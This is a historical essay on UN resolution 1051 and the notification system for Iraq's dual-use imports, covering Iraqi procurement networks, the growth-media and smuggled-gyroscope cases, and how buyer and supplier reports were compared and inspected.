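# Resolution 1051 and the monitoring of Iraq's dual-use imports, and whether its method could track AI chips

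## Iraq's weapons purchases and the first attempts to monitor them, 1970s to 1995

In March 1996 the United Nations Security Council adopted resolution 1051, which required Iraq, and every state whose companies sold to Iraq, to report any sale of certain listed goods before shipment. Staff at an office in New York compared the buyer's report with the seller's, and inspectors in Iraq then checked the goods. These reports were called notifications because they informed the monitors of a sale without requesting permission. Separate sanctions on Iraq, in force at the same time, required permission for most sales.

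The listed goods were dual-use items, meaning equipment, materials or technology that can serve either a permitted civilian purpose or a prohibited weapons programme. A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes under controlled conditions, can produce vaccine or anthrax. By October 1995 the inspectors monitoring Iraq for biological weapons work had 79 sites to cover, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Free trade in dual-use goods had already equipped Iraq's weapons programmes, but a complete ban would have stopped a good deal of ordinary industry and medicine.

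In 1991 the UN Security Council divided the monitoring of Iraq between two bodies. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) dealt with chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, dealt with the nuclear side. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff later wrote two histories of how Iraq made its purchases.

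### How Iraq bought a weapons industry

In the early 1970s Iraq began modernising its industry and armed forces together, and it developed its weapons programmes within the same complex of state factories. Its oil and excellent credit attracted foreign firms. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a chapter of the compendium UNMOVIC published in 2007, counts more than 200 foreign suppliers of major technology, equipment and materials that Iraq used directly in its chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 80 foreign bank branches took part in the transactions, and dozens of companies handled transshipment, the routing of goods through a third country, which can hide their final destination. Some suppliers knew they were equipping weapons programmes, but many did not. UNMOVIC withheld the names of countries and firms. It also based the chapter on a declaration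 Iraq submitted in 2002, so the totals depend on Iraq's honesty as well as on years of checking.

In the 1970s and early 1980s no international controls covered dual-use chemical and biological goods or missile technology, so Iraq had little need to hide its purchases. An Iraqi establishment opened an account at the Central Bank of Iraq or the Rafidain Bank, with a corresponding account at a bank abroad, and signed a contract with the supplier, who normally shipped the goods to the Iraqi port of entry. The chemical weapons programme placed its own orders.

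Iraq's dependence on imports varied by weapon. It imported about 95 per cent of the precursor chemicals from which it made its chemical weapons agents, and foreign contractors designed most of the plants. The missile programme relied on imported components, machinery and tools. Most of the biological weapons programme's equipment was also foreign, but the programme took it largely from Iraqi facilities that had acquired it earlier for legitimate work.

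In 1984, after a UN mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war, several governments began to require exporters to get government permission, called an export licence, to ship some of the chemicals involved. From 1985 a group of these governments coordinated their controls informally as the Australia Group, and later in the decade they extended licensing to dual-use chemical and biological equipment. In 1987 seven states formed the Missile Technology Control Regime to limit the spread of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

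Iraq acknowledged that these measures hindered its weapons programmes, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005). The chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment. The biological programme failed to buy the large fermenters it wanted for a dedicated plant, and a two-stage missile being developed with a foreign country ran into difficulties.

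Iraq responded by disguising the buyer. The State Organisation for Oil Refineries and Gas Industry, a real civilian body, handled contracts for the chemical weapons programme under cover of the oil business. The Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division bought for the research centre that housed the biological programme, and Iraq imported some laboratory equipment through its ministries of agriculture, oil and health.

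When a front inside Iraq was not enough, Iraq bought through a longer chain of intermediaries. A broker registered an office in a third country and obtained an end-user certificate there, a document in which the buyer states who will use the goods and for what. A foreign trading company then bought from the manufacturer on the broker's behalf, so the manufacturer never dealt with an Iraqi. Freight handlers moved the goods through several ports to one of Iraq's neighbours, and an Iraqi shipping company carried them into Iraq. Each intermediary needed its own bank accounts and added to the price. Still, Iraq obtained over 1,000 tonnes of precursors this way, including several hundred tonnes of one key chemical from a single supplier on a false certificate.

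Iraq also moved orders to countries that had no licensing yet, bought more than it needed in case of future shortages, and tried to buy foreign companies for their technology. Officials at Iraqi government offices abroad, most of them men connected with the intelligence service, paid cash to sellers who would take it.

UNMOVIC concluded that licensing had slowed Iraq considerably without stopping it, and that end-user certificates could not solve the problem of transshipment as long as nobody checked on the spot. One expects an inspection agency to recommend inspections. But the history of Al Hakam, the plant that Iraq built from 1988 to produce biological agents and later passed off as an animal-feed factory, supports the conclusion rather well. Iraq gave a false site and a false operator on the end-user certificate for a fermenter that it bought for the plant. It also signed a contract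 for a 5,000-litre fermenter, and this time the exporting side refused the licence. That looks like a success for export control. Yet in November 1988, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), issued that October, Iraq had simply moved nine large fermenters to Al Hakam from its own Veterinary Research Laboratories, and production began there the following spring. (The account comes from Iraq's declarations after August 1995, which UNSCOM had yet to verify.)

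Diversion means moving goods from their declared user or purpose to an undeclared one. It can happen without false paperwork. Even an honest certificate records only what the buyer intends on the day of the sale, so the government that approved the export can't learn from it how the goods are used in later years.

### Sanctions, disarmament and the monitoring plans

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council passed resolution 661, which required all states to prevent the sale or supply of goods to Iraq. A Council committee, usually called the 661 Committee or the Sanctions Committee, administered the embargo. Some dual-use items, such as vaccines, still reached Iraq lawfully.

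After the war, resolution 687 (1991) required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear-weapons-usable material, and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with the missiles' major parts and the plants for making them. Iraq also had to pledge never to acquire any of these again. Missiles below the range limit stayed legal, which gave Iraq a plausible reason to keep buying missile parts.

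On 11 October 1991, the Council adopted resolution 715, which approved UNSCOM's and the IAEA's plans for continuing to check that Iraq kept its promise never to rebuild its weapons programs. Annexes to the plans listed the items to watch. Paragraph 7 of the resolution asked the two bodies and the 661 Committee to work out a way of monitoring any future sales of such items to Iraq, and this request led to resolution 1051.

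The monitoring plans achieved almost nothing for two years because Iraq did not accept resolution 715 until 26 November 1993. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1994) records that, until then, Iraq made no declarations under the plans and impeded or blocked anything it considered monitoring. UNSCOM could only prepare for the work. The pace increased once Iraq accepted the resolution. UNSCOM carried out or started 29 inspections in ten months, all but five of them to set up the monitoring system, compared with 44 inspections of every kind in the previous thirty months.

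UNSCOM kept a running inventory of Iraq's dual-use equipment. Inspectors visited each site, listed the equipment, tagged the important pieces, installed cameras or air samplers where these would help, and wrote a protocol for later visits. Iraq had to update its declarations every six months, and UNSCOM intended to track each item until Iraq had used it up, disposed of it or worn it out. By July 1994 inspectors had tagged 182 pieces of missile-related equipment. During inspections in June and July 1995, the tags helped the chemical team find that Iraq had moved and used four major tagged items at two sites without authorisation. UNSCOM ordered Iraq to return them, and Iraq complied.

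Monitoring imports was to be the other half of the system. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995) explained that monitors inside Iraq should concentrate on technologies Iraq had mastered, since it could use these again without help, while trade monitors should concentrate on what Iraq could not make and would have to buy. Both halves therefore depended on knowing what Iraq had achieved before 1991 and through whom it had bought, but Iraq was concealing much of this information.

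### The missing growth media

Iraq claimed to have destroyed its files on the weapons programmes, but its purchases had also left records abroad that it could not destroy, held by its suppliers, their banks and their governments. UNSCOM asked governments for records and approached former suppliers directly. Inspectors read serial numbers and shipping marks off crates, went through accounts at Iraqi bank branches, and interviewed everyone from senior managers to the truck drivers who had delivered the goods.

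Governments varied in how much they cooperated. Several were unwilling to disclose how much help had come from their territory, and some gave their most sensitive information only after UN staff had shown that they could keep it confidential. Iraq did not know how much the inspectors had learned from its suppliers, and it often volunteered names that were new to the inspectors. One supplier's list of serial numbers helped UNSCOM account for Iraq's imported missiles. Other suppliers' records led inspectors to dozens of pieces of chemical processing equipment that Iraq had not declared.

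The most consequential find concerned growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories culture bacteria. In 1988 the import agency that served the biological programme imported nearly 39 tonnes of them. Iraq said the agency had bought them for the Ministry of Health, for diagnostic work in hospitals. UNSCOM rejected this explanation in its April 1995 report. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the 1988 imports would have lasted them nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five years.

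The media also came in the wrong packaging for hospitals, in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospitals normally receive packs of a kilogram or less, because media spoil quickly once opened. Most hospitals also use other types of media more often than the ones in this order. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but inspectors found evidence of further large-pack deliveries. Throughout the period, the Ministry of Health had kept buying small packs through its own import division, including packs of two media that the other agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of only months before.

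UNSCOM could find only some 22 tonnes. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to regional hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf war. This account implied that Iraq had sent none to regions that escaped the riots, including Baghdad, and had not restocked the looted hospitals from the tonnes still in storage in good condition. Iraq produced documents as evidence of the deliveries but later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

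According to UNMOVIC, the inspectors traced one supplier from original packaging they found in Iraq, then used its figures on types and quantities to press Iraq for an admission. On 1 July 1995, after four years of denial, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had produced agents in quantity, but it still denied having put any of them into weapons.

The growth media alone may not have forced Iraq's first admission, because Iraq was also bargaining. It had told UNSCOM in May that it would address the biological question in late June if it saw good prospects for the lifting of sanctions. The fuller admission came because Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had led the weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad for Jordan on 7 August. Ten days later Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and admitted to having filled 166 bombs and 25 missile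 warheads with biological agents. On 20 August officials directed the UNSCOM chairman to a farm near Baghdad, where a chicken house held more than half a million pages of documents.

The supplier's figures made Iraq's original account impossible to maintain before any defector spoke. They also limited what Iraq could claim in its new account. Iraq prepared a draft declaration in July 1995, and UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and media consumption to account for the missing tonnes of media.

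This reasoning compares what a country imports with what its civilian users can plausibly consume. It worked here because hospital demand was small and easy to estimate, and the surplus was enormous. A programme that bought a modest excess, or used equipment already in civilian hands, would have stood out less.

### Guidance parts from Moscow, 1993 to 1995

While UNSCOM was piecing together a record of Iraq's past purchases, Iraq was making new ones. The best-documented case involved gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure a missile's rotation and acceleration so that it can stay on course. Gyroscopes were an important item for import monitors to look for because, as UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, told the Middle East Quarterly, they were a bottleneck for Iraq's military industries in producing missiles with a range over 150 kilometres.

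The fullest account is *The Mystery of the Sunken Gyros* (Orlov and Potter, 1998), a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* investigation that relies partly on unnamed sources. The middleman was Wi'am Gharbiya, a 30-year-old Palestinian-Jordanian businessman. In the early summer of 1993 he signed a contract with Karama, an Iraqi missile firm, for parts of the guidance system used in the Scud, the Soviet missile on which Iraq had based its own missiles. Iraq paid him through a bank account in Amman, and he arrived in Moscow on 1 September.

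An Iraqi postgraduate student at Moscow State University interpreted for him. Through the student's acquaintances, he reached an institute in Sergiyev Posad, outside Moscow, that dismantled old missiles. He bought ten or twelve sample instruments there, apparently got them past customs with a bribe, and had them in Baghdad by the end of the year.

Larger orders followed. In August 1994 the director of another Iraqi missile centre, Modher al-Sadiq, promised Gharbiya $3.9 million in a secret protocol if he could supply items including precision guidance instruments. That November a delegation of Iraqi missile experts went to Moscow and signed dozens of protocols with Russian firms for engines, designs, production equipment and training. It is unclear how much of this Iraq received.

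In the spring of 1995 Gharbiya agreed to buy about 80 sets of guidance instruments from the institute, all taken from dismantled SS-N-18s, Soviet submarine-launched missiles built to carry nuclear warheads more than 4,000 miles. He promised the suppliers $120,000, payable once the Iraqi user had accepted the goods. The institute transferred the instruments to a front company registered in the same town, a second firm handled customs, and on Gharbiya's instructions the forms described the cargo as "micromotors". Royal Jordanian Airlines flew it to Amman in at least two consignments, in June and on 18 August. Two Iraqi experts inspected the June consignment, and at least part of it reached Baghdad by late July.

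On 15 August, a week after Hussein Kamel fled to Amman, Modher ordered some or all of the instruments in Baghdad thrown into the Tigris. On 10 November, acting on an intelligence tip, the Jordanian authorities seized 120 gyroscopes and 120 accelerometers that were still in Amman. In December, Iraqi divers working under UNSCOM's direction recovered more than 200 parts from the river, many with Cyrillic serial numbers. Orlov and Potter date the dives to 16 to 30 December, but another study, *800 Russian Gyroscopes to Iraq*, dates the recovery of the first six instruments to 9 December.

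The two UNMOVIC histories seem to disagree about who handed over parts from the deliveries that had already got through. In the 2005 version, UNMOVIC wrote that the third country's authorities intercepted a shipment "en route to Iraq, which subsequently handed over" parts from earlier deliveries to the United Nations. The wording could mean that either Iraq or the third country handed them over. In the 2007 version, UNMOVIC named Iraq.

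The reports from the time support the later wording. In mid-December 1995, UNSCOM told the Council in its *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) that Iraq denied trying to buy the components but had recently acknowledged that some were in the country. The following April, UNSCOM (1996) reported that some had reached Iraq in July 1995, while others had been waiting in a free port in Jordan. So Jordan stopped only the later delivery, and it was up to Iraq to surrender the components that had already arrived.

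"Handed over" is a generous description, because the government disclosed nothing to UNSCOM until mid-December, after the seizure in Jordan, and publicly denied the purchase that same month. The director of a major missile establishment, presumably Modher, told UNSCOM that he had destroyed everything in August and had informed his government that month and again in October. In October 1995, before the seizure, Iraq had also given UNSCOM 18 gyroscope instruments for prohibited missiles, which could be confused with Gharbiya's deliveries. UNSCOM reported these instruments separately, as part of its accounting for Iraq's missile components, and did not connect them with those deliveries.

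The figures are not fully settled. The Acronym Institute relayed a claim by Russian researchers that the deal covered more than 800 gyroscopes, while earlier reports had put the number seized at 115. Orlov and Potter count the 800 as components of all kinds, 240 of them gyroscopes. The divers recovered 33 gyroscopes and 26 accelerometers. Subtracting these and the Jordanian seizure from 240 of each leaves about 180 instruments missing, enough for some 30 missiles.

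The case never went to court in Russia. The government first denied that the parts were Russian, then opened a criminal investigation in April 1996 and closed it without recommending charges. Prosecutors said the institute had sold scrap metal, although the Iraqis had insisted on having samples tested at a Moscow guidance plant before shipment. Orlov and Potter believe that prosecutors could have used an article on false customs declarations if they had wanted to, but they also identify a gap in the law. A Security Council embargo binds exporters only once their state has put it into domestic law. Russia had accepted the embargo on Iraq, but it had no regulation in force that made a breach illegal until November 1997, more than six years after resolution 687.

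These were prohibited parts, not dual-use items, and anyone selling them under a false customs description would not have notified the UN, so comparing honest reports would not have revealed them. The parts were discovered through intelligence and the cooperation of Jordan's government. Inspectors were then able to follow the trail to the river because they had the right to enter Iraq.

### Drafting a system for imports

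UNSCOM and the IAEA had meanwhile been working on the mechanism that resolution 715 called for. In February 1994 they discussed the idea with export-control experts at a seminar, inviting governments whose firms had traded heavily with Iraq before the war. In May UNSCOM sent a proposal to the 661 Committee. The Committee's members seemed ready to agree but wanted a more exact list of goods, with technical specifications, and Iraq had also asked for more detail. Two more seminars and a revision of the annexes took until March 1995. Studies of the likely workload suggested no more than 2,000 shipments of dual-use goods in a normal year, and UNSCOM planned its staff and computers for that number.

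The proposal also asked governments to report anything they learned about Iraqi attempts to buy prohibited items, the kind of information that exposed Gharbiya.

The drafters first assumed that the mechanism would matter mainly after the Council had eased the sanctions, except for exempted goods such as vaccines. That assumption weakened in 1995, when the Council adopted resolution 986, which allowed Iraq to sell oil and spend the proceeds on humanitarian goods. This arrangement became the oil-for-food programme, and UNMOVIC gives the expected growth in trade as a reason for pressing ahead with a mechanism that would operate regardless of the state of the sanctions. The 661 Committee, UNSCOM and the IAEA submitted their joint text to the Council before the end of the year. By then UNSCOM had caught Iraq importing equipment for its missile plants without telling the Committee, and in most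 cases Iraq had falsely claimed that it bought the goods inside the country.

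## How the notification mechanism worked, as adopted in 1996

Tono Eitel, a German diplomat who chaired the 661 Committee, sent the Council the joint text with his *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (Eitel, 1995). The text had 29 numbered paragraphs, and its drafters called it "the mechanism". Eitel attached a letter from Ekéus on how the inspectors meant to apply the arrangement inside Iraq. He hoped for an early decision because UNSCOM and the IAEA were holding back their own preparations until the Council gave them a mandate, but the Council took almost four months to decide.

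### Informing instead of asking permission

The drafters wrote that the mechanism was "not a regime for international licensing". It obliged governments to tell the monitors about planned sales in good time. Under a licensing system, an official can stop a sale by refusing the application or not acting on it, whereas a notified sale goes ahead even if no official responds. The joint unit, the New York office where UNSCOM and IAEA staff would receive the reports, could ask questions about an ordinary dual-use item, and inspectors could examine it, but neither could forbid the shipment.

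The drafters never fully explained this choice, though most of the reasons are in their text. Iraq kept the right to buy goods for permitted purposes, so the procedure had to be quick enough not to obstruct those purchases. Governments had to be willing to report, so the drafters wanted the forms simple and the volume of data manageable. Each government could also decide how to collect the information from its companies, including through its own licensing system, and could impose stricter controls than the Council required. Giving a UN office a veto over their exports would have demanded far more of governments.

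The mechanism could be lenient at the point of sale because inspectors could examine the goods afterwards. The drafters pointed out that no other export control came with such rights of on-site inspection. A licensing official has to judge the buyer's intentions from documents before the goods are shipped, and the history of Al Hakam shows how unreliable those documents can be. An inspector, by contrast, can return to the same factory every few months.

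This leniency meant that by the time anyone noticed Iraq misusing an item, it would already be in the country. If the inspectors were ever absent, the forms would record what had entered Iraq but not what happened to it afterward. The drafters wrote that unrestricted inspections throughout Iraq must back up the reports.

The embargo remained in force alongside this mechanism. While sanctions lasted, the 661 Committee still had to approve any sale of listed goods as essential for civilian needs. The Committee was to consult UNSCOM or the IAEA on each request and inform them if it approved the sale, so that they could arrange to monitor the goods. (In 2002 the Council confined the Committee's review to a separate Goods Review List.) An Iraqi factory that wanted a listed pump in 1996 therefore needed permission from one UN body and had to notify another. Once the Council lifted the sanctions,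 only the notice requirement would remain, until the Council decided to end it.

The drafters concluded that the mechanism must be in place before the Council took any decision to reduce or lift sanctions on the listed items. The embargo kept the flow of dual-use goods small, and lifting it would release years of pent-up demand at once. If the Council had organised reporting only after lifting sanctions, equipment could have entered Iraq in the interval without inspectors knowing who had sold it, how much had arrived or where it had gone. Many governments also needed time to change their own rules before they could make companies report.

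### The vote of 27 March 1996

The Council adopted the mechanism at a meeting that lasted 35 minutes, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *3644th Meeting* (1996). All fifteen members voted in favour. France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States had sponsored the resolution, which approved both the 29 paragraphs and the principles in Ekéus's letter. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state, so all of them had to take part.

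Germany, Indonesia, Russia and the United States all called the mechanism a precondition for lifting sanctions, but they drew different conclusions. Indonesia wanted the Council to review the sanctions without delay once Iraq had complied, so that the suffering of its people could end. Russia said it could vote for the text partly because the mechanism would help create the conditions for easing sanctions. The American delegate, Karl Inderfurth, said that Iraq would one day have to convince the Council that it was committed to not rebuilding its weapons, "something we still very much doubt", and that only a new Iraqi attitude would bring the end of sanctions closer. Members could treat the same text as a step towards lifting the embargo or as a safeguard against lifting it too soon, which probably made unanimity easier.

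The members also disagreed about when the mechanism would start to matter. Eitel, speaking for Germany, wanted it applied as soon as possible because the humanitarian goods already reaching Iraq included dual-use items. The United Kingdom expected the flow to grow if talks on implementing resolution 986, the oil-for-food resolution, succeeded. Russia thought the mechanism could operate in practice only when Iraq began to import dual-use goods, after sanctions ended.

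The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1051 (1996)* gave UNSCOM and the IAEA 45 days, until 11 May, to send governments the information they needed to prepare. Iraq had to begin reporting within 60 days, by 26 May. Every other state would begin only when the UN Secretary-General and the head of the IAEA reported that they were satisfied with states' preparations, and the Council set no deadline for that. Until then, the joint unit would have no reports from other states to compare with Iraq's.

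Egypt's delegate had a more basic worry. The Council had never before created such an arrangement without a time limit, he said, and it placed unprecedented obligations on states and their national institutions. Russia was anxious that it should not become a model and noted with approval that the negotiations had strengthened its character as purely a system of notification. This suggests that a licensing scheme would have had trouble getting past at least one permanent member. Russia also wanted clearer rules on the deadlines, form and content of reports, and guarantees for trade secrets. "The devil is in the details," its delegate said. (He appears in the verbatim record as Fedotov, but in the press release from the UN (1996) as Vasiliy Sidorov.)

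The Council called on all states to adopt the necessary national measures as soon as possible, but it could not legislate for them. Russia, for example, had not yet made it illegal even to violate the existing embargo.

### Which goods had to be reported

The lists of goods were in the annexes to the monitoring plans, which UNSCOM and the IAEA had revised in March 1995. To help customs offices and export managers use the lists, the two bodies issued the UN's *Handbook for notifications of exports to Iraq* (1996) in two volumes. The volume with the procedures and forms was loose-leaf, which made sense because the monitors could amend the annexes if experience or new technology required it, after consulting interested states and notifying the Council.

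The *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq, SC Resolution (1051), Annex C* gave every item a code. The code began with N, C, B or M for the nuclear, chemical, biological or missile list, followed by the number of the paragraph that covered the item and then a category. Fermenters, for example, were B03010000-35, which meant the biological list, paragraph 3.1, and category 35 for fermentation equipment. An exporter who did not know the code could look up the ordinary name of the goods in an index, *Alphabetic Item Descriptions and Their Corresponding Commodity Designator Codes*. Some goods were on more than one list, such as titanium alloys (chemical and nuclear) and digital computers (missile and nuclear).

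The lists covered many ordinary commercial goods. The dual-use chemicals included chlorine, sulphur and isopropanol, an alcohol whose trade names in the handbook include a hand disinfectant. Powdered growth media had their own entry, with no minimum quantity, so the drums that Iraq imported in 1988 would have been reportable even if they were going to a hospital. Fermenters had no minimum size either. For other equipment, the drafters set thresholds to exclude small items. Laboratory shakers were listed only if their flasks held more than 5 litres in total, and corrosion-resistant chemical reactor vessels only if they held at least 50 litres.

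A threshold could also separate items Iraq had to report from items it was forbidden to have. Vacuum mixers of the kind used for solid rocket propellant were reportable from 110 litres and prohibited above 210. Most gyroscopes accurate enough for missile guidance were reportable, but certain types built to work at more than 100 times the acceleration of gravity were prohibited. An inspector could settle such cases by reading a specification, without judging Iraq's intent.

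The wording of the lists caused more difficulty than the numbers in them. On 18 April 1996, three weeks after the vote, the UN's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996) gave governments a compendium of terms, later included in the handbook as *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq, SC Resolution (1051), Annex A*. Its definitions had the same status as the annexes. Equipment is "usable in" a missile if it is suitable for one, even if nobody adapted it for that purpose. Equipment is "designed or modified" for some condition if development or alteration gave it the relevant properties, even if it has other uses. The entry for liquid-propellant pumps uses both phrases, so it covers a pump only if the pump is suitable for a missile and its maker designed or modified it to withstand strong vibration. Exporters of common water pumps therefore do not have to report every one.

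The compendium is also weak on technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Its lists cover this assistance as a form of technology, alongside hardware, but states had to scrutinise and control it only as far as their national legislation allowed. A government whose law did not cover a consultant's advice could let the consultant go to Iraq and still comply.

Iraq had to report every item covered by the plans and annexes, whether they named it or only described it in general terms. Supplier governments had to report only specifically identified items, which for biology meant those in a single appendix. This division makes sense as a way to limit the reporting burden, since a foreign manufacturer can look up a fermenter in an index but can hardly be expected to work out whether a general phrase covers its product in the hands of an Iraqi buyer. For some goods, however, the joint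 unit would receive only Iraq's report, because nobody outside Iraq was obliged to file one.

### A fermenter from order to inspection

Suppose a state factory near Baghdad makes baker's yeast and orders a 2,000-litre fermenter from a European manufacturer, and really does want it for yeast.

Iraq fills out its form as early in the transaction as it can, in English or French, and delivers it to the Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre, which serves both UNSCOM and the IAEA. Specialists there forward it to the joint unit. The form names the supplier and the yeast factory, describes the fermenter, and gives the expected date of shipment. The joint unit assigns the sale a unique number, separate from the commodity code, which identifies only the kind of goods.

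Iraq then has to give the number to the manufacturer and make sure the manufacturer understands its part in the process. The manufacturer informs its government, which files the second form in New York, also before shipment. If the shipping date or the buyer changes, Iraq and the supplier's government each have to tell the joint unit as soon as they know.

The joint unit now has two forms describing one sale, and they may well use different words. The manufacturer might call its product a jacketed vessel, which has its own code, while the factory calls it a fermenter. The transaction number shows that both forms refer to the same tank. A difference in quantity or buyer would matter more. If the European form listed two fermenters and the Iraqi form listed one, the inspectors would want to know where the other was going. If the forms named different buyers, one of them would be wrong.

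A manufacturer knows first-hand what it is shipping, in what quantity and when, but it usually knows the end user and the purpose only because the buyer told it. Two matching forms are therefore good evidence about the goods and the quantity, but rather weak evidence about the use, because both may repeat what Iraq said.

The joint unit could draw on experts from UNSCOM and the IAEA to judge what a particular tank could do. The drafters thought it important that the monitors could make such judgements independently, so that nobody could accuse them of partiality. The drafters also restricted the information in the forms to UNSCOM and the IAEA, because it might include trade secrets. The joint unit was not supposed to reveal what Iraq was buying, or from whom, to the European manufacturer's competitors or their governments.

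Staff stored the reports on paper and computer and compared them with Iraq's declarations and the results of inspections. Inspectors could learn from a form about a site they had never visited. Information about refused exports was also valuable because it might point to a prohibited project. No international office had existed to follow up when the licence for Al Hakam's fermenter was refused.

Iraq keeps full files on every reportable import, including contracts, shipping documents and letters of credit, at both the point of entry and the National Monitoring Directorate, the Iraqi body that deals with the inspectors. When the fermenter reaches Iraq, copies of its papers have to go with it to the yeast factory, where the technical documents stay. An inspector can then trace a tank on the factory floor back to the border, or use a file at the border to find the tank.

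At the factory, inspectors tag the fermenter if they think it needs one and add it to the site's written protocol. In his letter, Ekéus reserved the right to inspect not only declared buyers but any place in Iraq where inspectors had reason to expect reportable goods. He also reserved the right to station staff at border crossings and customs posts if experience showed that this worked. The extent of these checks would depend partly on how well Iraq cooperated. The drafters had accepted from the start that nobody would inspect every import.

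Iraq's duty to report continues after an item is tagged. If the yeast factory sells its fermenter abroad five years later, Iraq has to report the export, even if the factory has modified the fermenter. Otherwise, Iraq could explain any missing item by claiming it had been exported.

A chemical reactor vessel would leave more room for argument than a fermenter, because it is reportable only if it is corrosion resistant. This means that every surface in direct contact with the chemicals is made of certain listed materials. If a supplier's government believed that its product fell outside the definition and UNSCOM disagreed, the two had to try to resolve the dispute in confidential consultations. If these failed, either could take it to the Council or the 661 Committee. A government that cared about its reputation may have preferred to settle rather than defend its position before either body.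 But a stubborn government could also use the procedure to contest a request for a report while the goods were on their way.

### Prohibited goods, transit and excessive imports

The mechanism did require permission for a small class of goods. UNSCOM's plan prohibited Iraq from acquiring certain chemical and biological items but allowed limited exceptions, for which Iraq had to obtain UNSCOM's consent before the sale. Iraq passed the consent to the supplier, whose government attached it to its own report. Iraq could import vaccines needed in an emergency without prior consent, but had to notify UNSCOM at the same time. The IAEA's plan already required prior approval for nuclear transfers, and the mechanism would replace that requirement once sanctions ended.

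If Iraq tried to buy prohibited goods without consent, the supplier's government had to tell the joint unit what the supplier had told it. The drafters wrote only that governments would be "encouraged" to pass on anything else they knew. In resolution 1051, the UN Security Council went further and decided that states "shall" report any information they had about attempts to evade the mechanism or to supply prohibited items. But it tied this duty to the drafters' paragraphs, so a government that wanted to withhold intelligence could still argue that the milder wording applied. The gap was potentially serious, because an intelligence tip had led to the seizure of Gharbiya's guidance parts in Jordan.

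Customs authorities generally treat goods in transit as never having entered the country, so a transshipped crate can leave Europe for one destination and be redirected to Iraq on the way without anyone recording an export to Iraq. The drafters required a transit country to notify the joint unit if it received information that Iraq had become the final destination after the goods left their country of origin. Similarly, a government had to inform the joint unit if it learned that reportable goods in a bonded warehouse, where goods wait under customs control before import, were now bound for Iraq.

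Both rules depended on the government learning that goods were bound for Iraq, but neither obliged it to search transit cargo or question owners of warehoused goods. Similarly, the definition of a supplier covered anyone involved in a sale, but only if they became aware that the goods were ultimately going to Iraq. This extended the duty beyond the manufacturer to brokers and freight handlers, an improvement on controls that stopped at the first sale. But in the chains of intermediaries that Iraq had used, a manufacturer unaware of the destination had nothing to report, and the broker had a strong incentive to keep quiet.

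Excessive imports could be suspicious even if Iraq reported all of them. UNSCOM had already applied this reasoning to the growth media, and the mechanism made it a formal procedure. If the figures showed that Iraq was importing more of a dual-use item than its permitted industries could consume or export, or goods of a quality those industries did not need, UNSCOM and the IAEA would first inform Iraq and call on it to stop. The joint unit would then send a circular to all states, recommending that they sign no new contracts for the item until further notice. The monitors could also consult the suppliers' governments in confidence about contracts already signed.

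This was only a recommendation, but it was as close as the mechanism came to blocking trade in ordinary dual-use goods. The mechanism also caught stockpiling that a licensing official would easily miss. If ten countries each sold Iraq a reasonable amount of growth medium, none of them would know about the other nine sales, but the joint unit would see the total.

Russia objected to this rule in particular. At the vote, its delegate told the UN Security Council that he still had serious questions about the rule and that it must not become the beginning of a policy of double standards. A government told that its company could not deliver because Iraq already had enough might wonder who had supplied those goods, so Russia asked that UNSCOM show such a government what other countries had sold Iraq in the same class.

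The request was reasonable, but it was hard to reconcile with Russia's other demand, for guarantees on trade secrets. UNSCOM could have given national totals for a large market without exposing any company's business, but where a market has only two or three specialised manufacturers, a national total may reveal one company's orders. The resolution restricted the information to UNSCOM and the IAEA, and Russia had to hope that later procedures would meet its concern.

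### What a comparison of reports could reveal

There are four possibilities for goods that both Iraq and the supplier's government had to report. The fermenter is again the example, but this time Iraq may want it for something other than yeast.

| Who reports the sale | What the joint unit sees | Possible innocent explanation | What could reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and the supplier's government | Two forms for one transaction | The sale is honest | Differences between the forms; a missing or moved tag; use at the site that does not fit the declaration; total imports above civilian need |
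| Only the supplier's government | A sale that Iraq has not declared | Iraq is late, or the parties cancelled the sale | The missing Iraqi form; a search of the border post or the named buyer's site |
| Only Iraq | A purchase that no government has confirmed | The supplier's government is late or has not begun to report | The missing supplier's form; questions to that government; inspection of the goods and their papers |
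| Neither | Nothing | Both overlooked the duty | An unannounced inspection; an untagged item; Iraqi or foreign business records; intelligence; a customs seizure; a witness |

When Iraq and the exporting country both report a shipment, comparing their forms reveals contradictions, but inspectors have to check what happens to the equipment after it arrives. A fermenter can reach a yeast factory as declared and be moved to a weapons site a year later, and the two forms will still match. The inspectors still know from the forms that the fermenter exists and where it should be, so they can ask for an explanation if it is not there.

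The drafters most needed the second form for cases in which the supplier's government reported a sale and Iraq did not. Iraq could not be sure which governments would report or how promptly, so if it did not report a purchase, an honest exporter might expose it.

If only Iraq reports an import, the failure more likely occurred abroad. The seller may have hidden the sale from its government, or the government may not have made reporting a legal duty. The inspectors can still tag the goods, so the immediate danger in Iraq is smaller, but the missing form may point to a channel that Iraq could use for undeclared purchases. The joint unit would have to interpret such cases carefully, because only Iraq had to report some items, and no supplier's form would be expected for those.

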